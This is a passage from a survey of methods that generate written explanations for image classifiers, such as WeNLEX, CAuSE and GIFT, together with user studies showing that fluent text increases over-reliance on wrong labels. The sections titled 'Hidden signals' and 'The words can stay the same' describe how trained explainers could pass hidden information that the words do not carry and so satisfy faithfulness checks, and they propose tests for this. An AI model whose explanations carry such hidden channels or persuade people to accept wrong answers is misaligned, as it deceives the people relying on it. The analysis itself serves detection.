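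Yamauchi and colleagues argue that they use CLIP only to connect text with vision, and measure influence inside the classifier's own feature space. They do compute the gradient there, but the direction still comes from the map to CLIP. Their visualisations are a better answer. They moved a photograph's features a long way along $\hat{v}_t$ and synthesised an image whose features matched the result. For "vibrant blue plumage" the image showed blue, feather-like structures, and for "perched on rock" it showed rocky textures. Because the synthesis uses the classifier's encoder and not CLIP, the images could expose a bad translation. If the "wetland habitat" direction really encoded plumage, its image should show feathers. The examples are encouraging, but there are too few to show how often the words and directions match.

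### Other people's associations

CLIP also has its own biases. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), which proposes a new kind of concept bottleneck, says that spurious correlations are widespread in CLIP and directly affect concept models built on it. *From What to How* (2025) warns that predefined concept lists tend to overlook the features CLIP learned from biases in its image-text data. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still relies on the linear map and adds a second map from CLIP back to the classifier.

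One way to avoid CLIP's biases is to do without CLIP. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a CLIP-based translation could make a classifier look as if it were swayed by written words in a picture, when that is a known weakness of CLIP. Their alternative maps the classifier's features into the space of an ordinary text encoder. If $o_i$ is the probability that the original classifier gives label $i$, and $s_i$ is the similarity between the mapped features and that label's name, training minimises

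$$L=-\sum_i o_i\,\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

The loss is lowest when the similarities reproduce the classifier's own probabilities, including its mistakes. This addresses the complaint that Text-To-Concept ignores the classifier's head. A converted ResNet-50 scores 75.8% on ImageNet, close to the original's 76.1%.

However, the loss covers only the 1,000 class names. A word such as "orange" gets its position from the text encoder, which places it close to "goldfish" because the two words are related in language. The researchers present this as the reason their method can handle words outside its training data. It also means that "orange" could score highly for a white goldfish, or for a classifier that recognises goldfish by their tanks. The method therefore relies on a language model's associations instead of CLIP's. The 2025 network has the same weakness because it too learned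 from class names alone.

### Reasons missing from the concept bank

TEXTER and FaithTrace can choose only from a bank of phrases written by two other models. The instructions for writing the bank cover features of the background as well as the object, which is how "wetland habitat" could get in. But they also specify features that help to distinguish the class, so the models tend to write what a person would consider a good clue. If the classifier relied on one photographer's watermark that appeared in many of the heron photographs, the bank would probably not include it.

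*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* acknowledges that TEXTER can't retrieve a concept that is missing from its bank, though users can substitute a better bank. It suggests that uniformly low similarities or an unstable ranking may indicate an inadequate bank. FaithTrace's scores give less warning, because even without the watermark in the bank, some phrase about plumage or water would usually raise the heron logit and rank first with a positive score.

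Sammani and Deligiannis's method doesn't need a phrase bank, because GPT-2 can write any words. It explained a "jellyfish" label by a glow, and most of ImageNet's training photographs of jellyfish do show them glowing. But it also makes more mistakes, such as the garlic powder. It seems worth trying to combine the two approaches: a language model could propose phrases and then use their directional scores to propose better ones, much as LINE does for the labels of single neurons. The search would no longer be limited to the first 130 phrases, but it would still need a check that the photograph shows what the top-scoring phrase describes.

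## Can a generator be trained to explain the classifier instead of copying annotators?

Zero-shot methods avoid copying annotators by using no example explanations. Some recent work still trains on human explanations, but adds losses that rise when an explanation doesn't fit the classifier's behaviour. Another approach has language models describe the results of experiments on the classifier, without training a generator.

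### From a sentence back to an X-ray

*WeNLEX* explains a classifier that labels each of ten findings in a chest X-ray as positive, uncertain or negative. Its training is based on the idea that if a sentence captures what the classifier detected, an image generated from that sentence should affect the classifier in the same way as the original X-ray.

For each diagnosis that the classifier rates positive or uncertain, the generator takes the image's features, the full list of predictions and the name of the diagnosis. It outputs a sentence embedding, a list of 768 numbers that a decoder can turn into words. A small network called the image maker turns the embedding into a grey picture, which the classifier processes like any other X-ray.

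The reconstruction loss compares the classifier's features for the two images. If $f$ gives the features at a chosen layer, $G$ is the image maker and $\hat{e}_1,\dots,\hat{e}_K$ are the embeddings for the $K$ diagnoses explained, the loss is the distance

$$\Big\|\,f(x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(G(\hat{e}_k)\big)\Big\|.$$

The average is there because the features of the original X-ray mix all the diagnoses together, while each sentence covers only one.

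The classification loss penalises the generator if the classifier's prediction for the drawn picture differs from its original prediction for that diagnosis. The original prediction is the target even when it is wrong, so if the classifier predicts pneumonia for a healthy lung, it must predict pneumonia again for the picture drawn from the sentence. No annotator has to justify the mistake, which removes a major obstacle to explaining wrong predictions. This matters here because only 128 of the 1,038 predictions explained in the main test matched the radiologist's report on both diagnosis and evidence.

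Nothing so far stops the generator from producing gibberish that happens to make good pictures. A third loss therefore compares its embeddings with those of five clinician-written sentences per diagnosis. It compares the two groups as wholes and never pairs a clinician's sentence with an image, so it has no effect on which reason goes with which X-ray. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

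$$\text{MMD}^2=\bar{k}(X,X)+\bar{k}(Y,Y)-2\,\bar{k}(X,Y),$$

where $X$ is the set of generated embeddings, $Y$ the clinicians' set, and $\bar{k}$ the average similarity between members of two sets, from 0 to 1. Suppose the generated sentences have an average similarity of 0.7 to one another, the clinicians' sentences 0.5, and the two groups 0.4 to each other. The loss is $0.7+0.5-0.8=0.4$. It falls to zero if the generator's sentences become as varied as the clinicians' and as close to them as they are to one another.

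Thirty-five sentences, five for each of seven diagnoses, is very little data. But the text encoder and decoder had already been trained on a separate collection of chest X-ray reports, which is presumably where the system got most of its medical language.

### What each loss contributes

The researchers added the losses one at a time. For the masking test, they used CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, to locate the region that each sentence mentioned, and then covered that region. The evidence score measures whether the sentence cites the findings that the classifier itself predicted as evidence. The next column measures whether CheXagent could recover the predicted label from the sentence alone. The last column measures how much the sentences for one diagnosis repeat each other.

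| Version | Label changed when masked | Evidence score (out of 100) | Label recovered from sentence | Repetition (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised baseline, joint training | 97.63% | 10.37 | 89.97% | 8.8 |
| Adversarial language loss only | 94.72% | 4.88 | 71.77% | 41.6 |
| MMD only | 91.95% | 7.60 | 86.89% | 10.4 |
| MMD and reconstruction | 92.48% | 9.30 | 77.84% | 2.7 |
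| All three losses, post hoc | 91.48% | 9.40 | 90.46% | 4.0 |
| All three losses, joint training | 95.65% | 10.61 | 91.21% | 1.9 |

The baseline, which learned to copy radiologists' sentences, scores highest on the masking test, at 97.63% against 91.48% for the post hoc version of *WeNLEX*. This doesn't show that its explanations are more faithful, because the two systems explain different classifiers. The baseline's classifier was trained together with its generator, while the post hoc version explains a classifier that was trained alone. One classifier may change its output more readily when part of the image is masked.

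The four post hoc versions do explain the same classifier, but their results are less favourable to the method. The adversarial version, in which a second network learns to distinguish generated embeddings from clinicians' embeddings, has the highest masking score of the four, although it has no faithfulness loss and its sentences are close to stock phrases. When the reconstruction loss is added to MMD, masking changes about five more labels in 1,038, but adding the classification loss more than cancels this gain. Over three further training runs, the full post hoc version averaged 92.14%, barely above the 91.95% of the version with neither faithfulness loss. Without a control that masks an equally large region elsewhere, the test gives little reason to think that these losses made the explanations more faithful.

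The evidence score is more promising, rising from 7.60 to 9.30 with the reconstruction loss. But repeated runs of the full version had a standard deviation of 1.16, so this gain may partly be due to chance, and all the scores are low. The loss has a much clearer effect on variety, reducing repetition from 10.4 to 2.7, as one would expect if the sentences had to carry information about each particular X-ray.

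The classification loss mainly makes the label easier to recover from the generated sentence, raising recovery from 77.84% to 90.46%. A sentence can satisfy this loss by naming the diagnosis, whatever reason it gives. This is the label leakage that complicates simulatability tests.

The choice of layer for the reconstruction loss also matters, though no layer was clearly best. The researchers used the second of the network's four main blocks, whose output has 401,408 numbers. Features this early in a network mostly encode shapes and textures across the whole picture, including many that never affect the diagnosis, so matching them rewards a sentence for describing the X-ray rather than for identifying what decided the label. The 1,024 numbers just before the classification layer would be a better target in principle, but using them produced more repetitive sentences and an evidence score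 of only 7.99.

With joint training, the classifier's AUC rose from 65.13 to 67.34, where 50 is chance. To stop the classifier from reshaping its features to suit the drawn pictures, the researchers processed those pictures with a frozen copy of the classifier, updated every 1,000 steps. The result is a counterexample to the view that building in explanations lowers accuracy, though it is a small gain on a weak classifier.

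### Hidden signals

*WeNLEX* uses its decoder to turn embeddings into words only after training. Leaving the decoder out of training saves time and lets gradients pass directly from the classifier to the generator. However, the image maker, which trains alongside the generator, then receives an embedding of 768 numbers instead of a sentence.

Many slightly different embeddings will decode to the same words, and the two networks could learn to use those differences to pass information that the words leave out. A small change in one number might make the image maker draw a white patch at the bottom of the left lung. The features would match and the losses would fall, even though the decoded sentence mentioned only fluid. MMD limits this by keeping the embeddings close to the clinicians', but very small shifts can still carry hidden information.

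One could test for a code by decoding each embedding into words, encoding those words again, and giving the new embedding to the image maker. If the resulting picture matched the original much less closely, the first embedding must have carried information that the words did not. The paper doesn't report such a test, but it does report a version for lay readers, for which GPT-4o rewrote the clinicians' sentences in simpler language. In one example, "atelectasis or scarring" became "barely visible", which no longer names a diagnosis. CheXagent recovered the label from only 64% of the lay sentences, yet the masking score stayed at 91.43%.

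Even an image maker that doesn't exploit the losses could let a false explanation pass. Suppose someone used the same method on the husky classifier that relies on snow, and the generator wrote "pointed ears and a thick grey coat". If the image maker's training pictures showed huskies only on snow, it would draw snow even though the sentence doesn't mention it. The classifier would output "husky" for the picture, its features would match, and the false explanation would satisfy both losses. The method can expose a missing reason only if the image maker doesn't add it to the picture.

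### Swapping internal states

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) acts on the classifier's internal states instead. The classifiers take an image and a text, such as a question or a meme's caption, and the encoder combines both into one feature vector. The researchers train a separate explainer without changing the classifier.

The explainer uses GPT-2, which receives the classifier's feature vector in place of its first word and writes a label and a reason. An extra network condenses GPT-2's output into a vector of the same length as the original features, and a copy of the classifier's head predicts a label from that vector. Four losses train the explainer. One trains GPT-2 to reproduce annotators' explanations, one trains the copied head to predict the classifier's label, and one keeps the copy's weights close to the original's. The fourth uses interchange interventions.

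An interchange intervention runs a network on one input, records the value of a neuron, then runs the network on a second input with that neuron fixed at the recorded value. The output shows what the neuron's value contributes. If the neurons of two networks can be paired so that intervening on paired neurons always has the same effect on both outputs, one network is a causal abstraction of the other. This is stricter than requiring the same labels, because two networks can label every input the same way for different reasons.

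An invented example with two neurons shows the difference. In the head of the husky classifier, $h_1$ measures snow, $h_2$ measures pointed ears, and the score for "husky" over "German shepherd" is $4h_1+h_2-2$. The base is a husky on snow, with $h=(1,1)$, a score of 3 and a probability of 0.95. The source is a German shepherd on grass, with $h=(0,1)$, a score of $-1$ and a probability of 0.27. The copied head could have neurons $k_1$ and $k_2$ and the score $k_1+4k_2-2$, with $k=(1,1)$ for the base and $k=(1,0)$ for the source. Its scores would also be 3 and $-1$, so a loss that only compares labels or probabilities would be zero.

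The swap holds the first neuron at its base value while each head processes the source. In the classifier, $h_1$ goes from 0 to 1 and the probability of "husky" jumps from 0.27 to 0.95. In the copy, $k_1$ was already 1, so the probability stays at 0.27. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions after the swap,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

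which is zero when they are equal and about 1.08 here. Training would push the copy's first neuron to respond to snow as the classifier's does. In practice, each training step swaps a random 20% of the neurons in both heads.

### Results on memes, questions and photographs

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested CAuSE on VQA-X, e-SNLI-VE and Facebook's Hateful Memes, where the task is to decide whether a meme is offensive. The memes had no human-written explanations, so GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and people edited about half of those in the test set.

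The main test changes the classifier's feature vector just enough to change the classifier's label, then checks whether the explainer's label changes to match. Some explainers rarely produce a usable label after this change, so the final score is the harmonic mean of the agreement rate and the share of usable outputs. One explainer agreed with the classifier 83% of the time but produced a usable label in only 10% of cases, so it scored 18. The table compares a version trained on annotators' sentences and the classifier's labels with the full method, which adds the swaps and weight matching.

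| Classifier | Memes, without swaps | Memes, full | e-SNLI-VE, without swaps | e-SNLI-VE, full | VQA-X, without swaps | VQA-X, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | 10.5 | 52.7 | 41.3 | 76.2 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| VisualBERT | 40.7 | 51.5 | 68.9 | 63.8 | 9.9 | 40.2 |
| FLAVA | 45.2 | 25.1 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 29.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen-VL | 65.6 | 66.0 | 69.6 | 80.8 | 8.3 | 28.7 |

The full method does better in ten of twelve cases, sometimes by a wide margin. It adds the swaps and the weight matching together, so the table can't show which of them helped. Every result also comes from a single training run.

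The test also checks only whether the explainer's label follows the classifier's, so an explanation that starts with the right label can pass even if its reason is invented. Given a black-and-white photograph and the question "Is a storm going on?", the classifier answered yes and CAuSE explained, "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this reveals a shortcut in the classifier. They may well be right, and an annotator would be unlikely to give that reason, but the researchers didn't check whether a colour version of the photograph would change the answer.

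They came closer to testing the reasons by having a multimodal model rank explanations against a heatmap of the words and regions that had influenced the classifier. If all the versions were equally good, each would score 1. CAuSE scored between 1.01 and 1.15, and the versions without the swaps scored between 0.67 and 0.98. The lead is modest and depends on both the heatmap and the model that did the ranking.

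### The words can stay the same

The swaps train the copied head, which never receives the finished sentence. GPT-2 scores each of about 50,000 vocabulary items at every position in the sentence, and the extra network uses each item's total score over all positions. A slight rise in the score for "blizzard", far too small for GPT-2 to choose the word, could pass information about the snow to the copied head while the sentence mentioned only pointed ears.

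Information about snow could plausibly end up in the scores of words that GPT-2 doesn't choose. That would satisfy both the loss on annotators' sentences, which discourages the word "snow", and the swaps, which require the information to reach the copied head. To check, one could build the copied head's input from the chosen words alone and see whether the head still responds correctly to the swaps.

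The theoretical argument has the same gap. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier in an idealised case, where everything between the feature vector and the copied head returns that vector unchanged. In that case the explainer behaves exactly like the classifier, but it would do so whatever sentence GPT-2 wrote.

CAuSE sensibly trains on an annotator's explanation only when the classifier's answer is right, so it never trains on a justification of a label the classifier didn't choose. When the classifier is wrong, CAuSE learns to match the classifier's label without a human explanation to copy. Its wording in those cases still comes only from what annotators wrote about correct labels.

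### Editing the image until the label changes

A counterfactual image is a photograph altered as little as possible so that the classifier gives it a different label. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) made such images in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* by replacing a region of one photograph with a region from another. Newer methods use image generators, guided by the classifier's gradients, to change objects, faces or lighting. Counterfactual images are good evidence about the classifier, but a person has to work out what changed and which change mattered.

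*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) makes counterfactual versions of many images, about 100 to 150 in the main experiments, and uses a captioning or vision-language model to list the differences between each image and its counterfactual. A language model then reads all the lists and proposes rules that could explain the changes of label. The labels appear only as "class 0" and "class 1", a clever precaution because a model given the class name "old" could propose wrinkles without using the lists. *GIFT* was published in a journal in 2026, but the figures here are from the 2024 preprint.

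A single pair isn't enough to identify the rule. If a red metal ball turned brown and the label changed, the classifier might be detecting red objects, red metal objects or the absence of brown ones. Comparing many pairs narrows the possibilities, but the captions contain errors and the language model may misinterpret them, so GIFT checks each proposed rule in two steps.

The first step is a cheap filter. Another model answers whether the concept $c$ from the rule, such as "red object", is present in each image, and GIFT computes how much of the uncertainty about the concept the classifier's label $y$ removes, $I(c;y)/H(c)$. This measures only correlation. For the concepts that pass, an image editor adds the concept to images $x$ that lack it and removes it from those that have it. If $M(x)$ is the classifier's label, 0 or 1, and $x^{+c}$ and $x^{-c}$ are the edited images, the effect on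 one image is

$$\text{ICE}(x)=\begin{cases}M(x^{+c})-M(x) & \text{if } x \text{ lacks the concept,}\\ M(x)-M(x^{-c}) & \text{if } x \text{ has it.}\end{cases}$$

The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the absolute value of a concept's average effect on the classifier's label over all the images. For example, a classifier might detect red metal objects, while the proposed rule is "contains a red object". If adding a red object changes the label in 20 of 100 images, because many of the added objects aren't metal, and removing red objects changes it in 66 of 100 others, the CaCE is $(20+66)/200$, or 43%.

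### Which rules and biases GIFT recovered

The easiest test used CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with simple coloured objects. Zablocki and colleagues trained 12 classifiers on hidden rules, such as whether a scene contains a yellow rubber object. For 11 of them, the true rule had the highest CaCE. For the other, a classifier for red metal objects, the language model proposed "red object" (43%) and "metal object" (12%). When they combined the two by hand, the score rose to 62%. Captions that described each image separately, instead of the differences within a pair, led to the true rule for only 4 of the 12 classifiers.

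These scores also show that the check is imprecise. With perfect edits, a true rule should score close to 100%, because the classifiers were right at least 96% of the time. The true rules scored between 24% and 72%, so the editor or the model that detects concepts must often have failed. CaCE is therefore more useful for ranking rules than for measuring how much a concept matters.

The second classifier sorted photographs of celebrities into "old" and "young". No single concept had a large effect, and the highest score was 10.5%, for glasses, which are associated with the label "old" in the training data. Zablocki and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the classifier doesn't depend too much on any one attribute. Given the results on CLEVR, weak edits could also partly explain them. Combining concepts made the role of glasses clearer. Every combination that included glasses scored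 between 21.7% and 26.8%, while the two without them scored about 8%.

In the hardest test, GIFT had to explain a classifier with a planted bias. Other researchers had trained the classifier to decide from a dashboard photograph whether a car can turn right, after relabelling the training images so that any vehicle on the left meant "cannot turn right". GIFT's top three explanations were dense traffic (51%), dense traffic in the left lane (45%) and dense traffic close to the car (27%). The explanation that named the left lane ranked second, and a user would have to notice that traffic on the left is an odd reason not to turn right. But the correlation filter had already separated the lanes, scoring the left lane 10.3% and the middle lane 0.3%.

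A language model asked to guess possible biases from the label names didn't propose this one. In an earlier study, 35% of people who looked at counterfactual images without captions overlooked it. GIFT needed at least 20 pairs of images to find it reliably, compared with about three for the rules on CLEVR, because captions of street scenes contain far more noise.

GIFT can find only what its image generator can change. Zablocki and colleagues note that the generator they used for faces can't be used to test the position of objects, so they chose a different one for the traffic scenes. For example, if a generator couldn't replace the snow under a husky, GIFT would have no image pairs in which the snow disappeared.

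### A rule for the classifier or a reason for one photograph

GIFT, the SAIA agent and *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) all explain what a classifier does in general. *DEXTER* needs no photographs. It adjusts text prompts until an image generator produces pictures that strongly activate the classifier, and a language model bases its explanation on those pictures. General explanations suit someone deciding whether to use a classifier at all. A bias is also easier to recognise in one rule than in hundreds of sentences about individual predictions.

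But a general rule may not apply to the photograph in front of the user. A classifier that mostly relies on snow to recognize huskies will still label some correctly on grass, and "it relies on snow" doesn't explain those predictions. GIFT's check could help explain single images, because it computes the effect of an edit on each image before averaging. One could take the rules that GIFT found, apply each edit to the user's photograph, and report the rules whose edits change its label. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (Penzel, 2026) does something similar. It extends the causal concept effect to gradual edits of a single image and adds a test of statistical significance. Gradual edits would also help when a photograph contains two cues that are each enough for the label, since removing one may lower the score without changing the label.

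### What each faithfulness claim rests on

| | *WeNLEX* | CAuSE | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it intervenes on | Text, by turning it into a new image | Neurons in the classifier's head and in a copy | The image |
| Example explanations needed | Five per diagnosis, plus other medical reports | Thousands per dataset | None for the classifier's labels |
| Cost for a new classifier | Retrain the generator | Retrain about 450 million parameters | Make counterfactual images, then edit about 200 images per rule |
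| Result | A sentence per diagnosis | A label and a reason per input | Rules for the whole classifier |
| Evidence for faithfulness | The drawn image gives similar features and predictions | The copy reacts to swaps as the classifier does | Editing the named feature changes the label |

GIFT seems to need the least data, but it requires a good image generator for the subject, and the researchers had to train one for CLEVR. Once trained, CAuSE takes the least compute to run, since explaining an input requires only GPT-2 and a small network.

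The most important difference between the methods is whether they check the words. GIFT gives its phrase to an image editor that wasn't used to generate it, so a private code won't work, and a phrase that the editor interprets differently will usually fail. The other two methods check numbers that accompany the words.

Both could use GIFT's check as a training signal. The 2016 bird generator used REINFORCE to learn from a reward on whole sentences. REINFORCE works with any reward, so the reward could be how far the classifier's score falls when an editor removes what the sentence names. Each sampled sentence would then require at least one edited image, which would make training slow. The reward would also need a penalty for large edits, or the generator would soon learn to write "because there is a dog", since removing the whole dog would lower the score.

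## Do written explanations help people judge a classifier's predictions?

An explanation can correctly name a classifier's evidence and still not help the reader. To test whether explanations help, researchers have people accept or reject a classifier's labels with and without explanations. The answer depends on what they measure, which may be whether people like the explanations, whether their decisions become more accurate, or whether they get better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

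### Liking, accuracy and reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. To rely on advice appropriately, people have to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone do this. If a classifier is right with probability $a$, and a person accepts a share $h$ of its right labels and rejects a share $r$ of its wrong ones, the share of labels they judge correctly is

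$$a\,h+(1-a)\,r.$$

Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, and an explanation raises people's acceptance of correct labels from 70% to 80% but lowers their rejection of wrong ones from 50% to 35%. The accuracy of their judgments rises from 66% to 71%, even though they catch fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

Whether people like an explanation is the easiest outcome to measure and the least informative. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted a system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when its labels came with text and marked image regions. The extra trust helps only if it goes to the right labels. Readers' acceptance of the neuron pipeline's texts has the same limitation. Park and colleagues' guessing test did ask people to spot mistakes, but participants didn't see the prediction, as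 a real user would.

### Chest X-rays with text, heatmaps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) measured all three outcomes in 85 medical students and doctors who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each one, a classifier suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion came with no explanation for 20 X-rays, a heatmap for 20, a sentence for 20, and both a heatmap and a sentence for the other 20. The researchers chose the cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time in every condition.

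A generator trained on MIMIC-NLE, the collection of radiologists' sentences, produced the explanations from the image features and the predicted label. Three radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained.

Participants preferred text explanations, which had the best average rank of the four conditions (1.85). Heatmaps ranked last at 3.11, just behind no explanation. Participants also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both used the same classifier.

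Participants' overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. When the classifier's suggestion was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 points lower than with heatmaps and 7.3 points lower than with both. Participants agreed with the classifier 67.3% of the time with text alone, against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This extra agreement helped when a correct suggestion came with a poor explanation, where accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with heatmaps.

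Most worryingly, when the classifier's suggestion was wrong but the explanation was highly rated, text made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the classifier than no explanation did. Such an explanation might correctly describe a white area in the lung that would fit the wrong diagnosis. Methods like the phrase critic, which pick sentences that are true of the picture, could therefore make wrong labels harder to catch.

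Bad heatmaps seem to have worked as a warning. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they found the heatmap more useful the lower the radiologists had rated it. Text explanations showed no such pattern. A heatmap that highlights the shoulder when the label is "pneumonia" is obviously wrong, but a sentence generated for that label nearly always sounds plausible.

The differences between conditions are modest, and several were no longer significant after correction for multiple testing. The study also reports the drop on wrong suggestions relative to the two visual conditions, but compared with no explanation, it reports a clear drop only for the highly rated texts. On its own, the study is moderate evidence that text causes over-reliance.

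### Skin photographs and the general public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked 623 people without medical backgrounds whether photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Everyone saw 12 photographs, and the classifier was right about 10 of them. Each person was assigned one kind of explanation. For the written explanations, the researchers gave the classifier's label to GPT-4V, a vision-language model, and had it write a reason. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed when they decided with the classifier rather than alone.

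| What people saw with the label | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People followed the classifier more when they were given text explanations, so text has the largest gain, the largest loss and the best total. The total is best only because the classifier was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a weaker classifier, text would do worse than the bare label once its accuracy fell below about 58%. The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, but the extra loss from text on wrong labels, compared with the bare label, is significant.

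In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in photographs of various skin conditions. Their accuracy without help was 11.5%. The label alone raised it by 25.8 percentage points and the label with text by 17.7, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong labels hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, with or without text, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

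That conclusion is probably too strong. Doctors who get one case in nine right have very little accuracy to lose, so a wrong label could sway them often without changing their accuracy much. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence, since the students relied on the classifier more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. The protection also depended on whether physicians made their own diagnosis before seeing the classifier's output. When they saw the output first, the share who were never right unless the classifier was right rose by 19 points with text explanations, more than with any other kind.

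### Dogs, birds and buildings

The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) had people judge a classifier's predictions of dog breeds. Every participant saw heatmaps alone for some photographs and heatmaps with a GPT-4o narrative for others. Both conditions included right and wrong predictions, so the researchers could compare the text's effect on each. The narratives made people more confident, especially when the classifier was right, but didn't make them more accurate overall. They also made people more likely to accept wrong predictions.

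This seems at odds with the chest X-ray study, where participants did at least as well with text and a heatmap as with a heatmap alone when the suggestion was wrong. Kayser and colleagues' participants, however, had medical training and could compare the sentence with the marked region. Someone who can't tell a malamute from a husky may see a highlighted muzzle, read about the muzzle, and count these as two reasons to believe the prediction.

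*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder effect. With explanations, people followed 74.6% of right advice, up from 69.9%, and overrode 37.7% of wrong advice, down from 40.0%. The drop in overrides was not statistically significant, but the margin of error does not rule out a real drop. According to the paper, the gain should not be taken as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

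*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested how wrong explanations affect people's decisions, using sentences from the 2016 bird generator. Each of the 136 participants first named the species in a photograph without help, then saw the classifier's label with an explanation and answered again. About half got sentences, and the rest got example photographs. Everyone saw three birds for each combination of right or wrong label and right or wrong explanation. The effect of a wrong sentence on whether people adopted a right label depended on how much they knew about birds. A later review of the study describes non-experts as the group that wrong explanations harmed most.

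In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied what people learn from incorrect explanations. Their 160 participants sorted buildings into three architectural styles, with AI labels that were always correct. Some also read GPT-4o's reasons for the labels, which the researchers had made either correct or incorrect. Afterwards, everyone classified new buildings without the AI. Those who had read correct reasons scored 72.5%, those who had read incorrect ones scored 63.3%, and those who had seen only labels scored 65.4%.

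Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, but the difference between right and wrong reasons was not significant ($p = 0.085$). Between the tests before and after the task, scores rose by 13.7 points for people who read right reasons and 13.8 for people who saw only labels, so even right reasons taught people no more than the labels did.

### Why a fluent sentence persuades

Xu and colleagues propose that text persuades because it is easy to take in. Readers have to interpret a heatmap or compare similar photographs, whereas a sentence connects what is visible to a conclusion and leaves them feeling that they understand. Readers also learn from the text where to look and what to look for. In one case, the classifier labelled a harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Few moles are perfectly symmetrical, so a reader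 who looks for a mismatch will probably find one.

A reader can mistake a written explanation for further evidence that the label is right. Suppose that 80% of a classifier's "melanoma" labels are right, so the odds are 4 to 1. A reader who assumes that a convincing reason is three times as likely to accompany a right label as a wrong one will raise the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. But GPT-4V wrote a reason for every label it received. If its reasons for wrong labels are just as convincing as those for right ones, the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

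Someone who can check an explanation against the image may see that the reason it gives is weak. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a news article on the skin study, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the same explanation to form an opinion. Non-experts even found vague or generic explanations more convincing. That makes sense if they don't check the explanations, since a vague claim is harder to contradict.

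However, none of the experiments described here isolated the effect of fluency. Text differs from a heatmap in content as well as in how easy it is to read, and GPT-4V's prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. Morrison and colleagues varied the tone of the bird sentences by adding words such as "definitely" or "might be", and found no detectable effect on how often people switched from a wrong answer to a right label. A more direct test would present the same features either as polished prose or as a bare list. If people accepted wrong labels equally often either way, fluency would not be the main reason they accepted them.

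### When text helps

Written explanations have the best support when they are combined with a marked region of the image. In Kayser and colleagues' study, this combination helped when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, meaning a good explanation for a right suggestion or a poor one for a wrong suggestion. Accuracy in those cases was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone, and the benefit remained significant after correction for multiple testing. A sentence about fluid at the base of the left lung is easier to check if a heatmap shows where the classifier's evidence is. But the combination had no significant advantage over all cases, and users can't choose to see only the well-matched ones.

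The reader also has to be able to refute the claim. beSpacific's *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* summarises experiments in which people judged whether statements were true. Deceptive explanations were less credible when they were logically invalid, because a reader can catch a bad inference without knowing the subject. In the building study, the researchers made sure that participants could not rule out any part of the wrong reasons by looking at the picture, which may be why participants had trouble with those reasons.

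Knowledge of the subject helps, but it is unclear how much is enough. Participants in the chest X-ray study had relevant training and still over-relied on text. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result, from 101 radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. The radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short case notes, either alone or with advice from GPT-4. Those who read its step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who got a short answer with little or no explanation.

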